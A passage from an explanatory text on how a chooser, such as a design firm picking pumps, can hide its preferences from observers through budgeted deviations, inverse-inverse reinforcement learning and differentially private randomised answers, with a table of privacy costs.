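This makes the model testable, but it doesn't help a tool that always shows two options. If A's utility were 1 higher and every comparison revealed by picking A cost 1 more, all the picks would stay the same. The tool would have to vary the number of options or assume something about the costs, such as that they depend only on a pump's efficiency.

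### Small deviations within a budget

Other methods let choosers decide how much to give up to hide their goals. In Lourenço and colleagues' work, the investor sets a limit on the extra cost, such as 5%, and can then look for the portfolio within that limit that moves the rival's estimate furthest from the truth. The investor could also choose a portfolio that no estimate would explain, but the rival might then realise the investor was hiding something. A rival might also work out a fixed rule for hiding, so Lourenço and colleagues propose choosing at random among several portfolios while keeping the average cost within the limit.

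*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) describes how a chooser can use small, planned deviations to counter revealed-preference tests, which check whether a utility function or a budget of a given form could explain a series of choices. In the paper's main case, the observer already knows the chooser's utility and wants to find the budget. A design firm could face the same problem if a supplier varied its offers to find out how much the firm could spend.

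The true budget normally passes the test by some margin, and the observer trusts a budget more when the margin is wide. The chooser therefore acts in each round as if the budget were slightly different, making the smallest changes that reduce the margin by a chosen fraction. If the margin falls to zero or below, the observer can no longer rely on the test to identify the true budget.

Pattanayak and colleagues simulated a radar that chose its signal in 100 rounds while an opponent varied the interference. Stronger masking required larger departures from the radar's power budget, but even small departures made the opponent's estimate much worse. A firm using this method would overspend on some purchases or settle for worse pumps on others. The method hides the budget but not the weights, and it assumes that the observer doesn't suspect masking.

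### Randomised answers

Only deliberate randomisation comes with a guarantee that the designer can state in advance. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, apply Warner's idea to Bradley–Terry picks. The designer answers honestly, but software on their own computer sometimes reverses the pick before sending it. It sends the true pick with probability

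exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε))

The reported pick is then differentially private at level ε, regardless of the utility gap or how consistent the designer is. The software reverses picks at a known rate, so the tool can correct for the reversals when it fits the weights. This correction requires more answers, by a factor of ((exp(ε) + 1) / (exp(ε) − 1))² when the options are nearly tied.

| ε for each answer | How often the software sends the true pick | Answers needed, compared with honest reporting | Total ε after 50 answers |
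|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 1.2 times as many | 150 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 times as many | 50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 17 times as many | 25 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 400 times as many | 5 |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 10,000 times as many | 1 |

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee for each answer can do fundamentally better. In their simulations of 1,000 to 10,000 answers, the error in the weights fell as answers accumulated, even with randomised picks. The method therefore hides whether any one answer was true while still allowing the weights to be estimated.

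This suits their intended use, in which many people each contribute a few picks to train an AI model, but not a designer who wants to hide their weights, because the values in the last column of the table add up over a session. Spreading a fixed total ε over more answers doesn't help the tool. With a total ε of 1, a single answer at ε = 1 carries about 40 times as much information about a near-tie as 50 answers at ε = 0.02 combined.

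Adding noise once, while fitting the weights, adds much less error than reversing individual picks. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the extra error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. But someone has to collect the unaltered picks, and the privacy guarantee covers only single answers. The method outputs the fitted weights, so anyone who sees them learns approximately what the designer values.

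A designer can avoid most of these drawbacks by running the tool on their own computer and keeping the picks there. Fioretto and colleagues distinguish security, which keeps outsiders away from data, from privacy, which limits what outsiders can infer from anything the owner releases. A design firm's finished product is such a release. If the firm buys pump A when B and C were also available, a rival who trusts it to choose well can infer that the firm gives efficiency more than 1.5 times as much weight as lightness. The rival can't tell from that purchase alone whether the ratio is 2 or 20.
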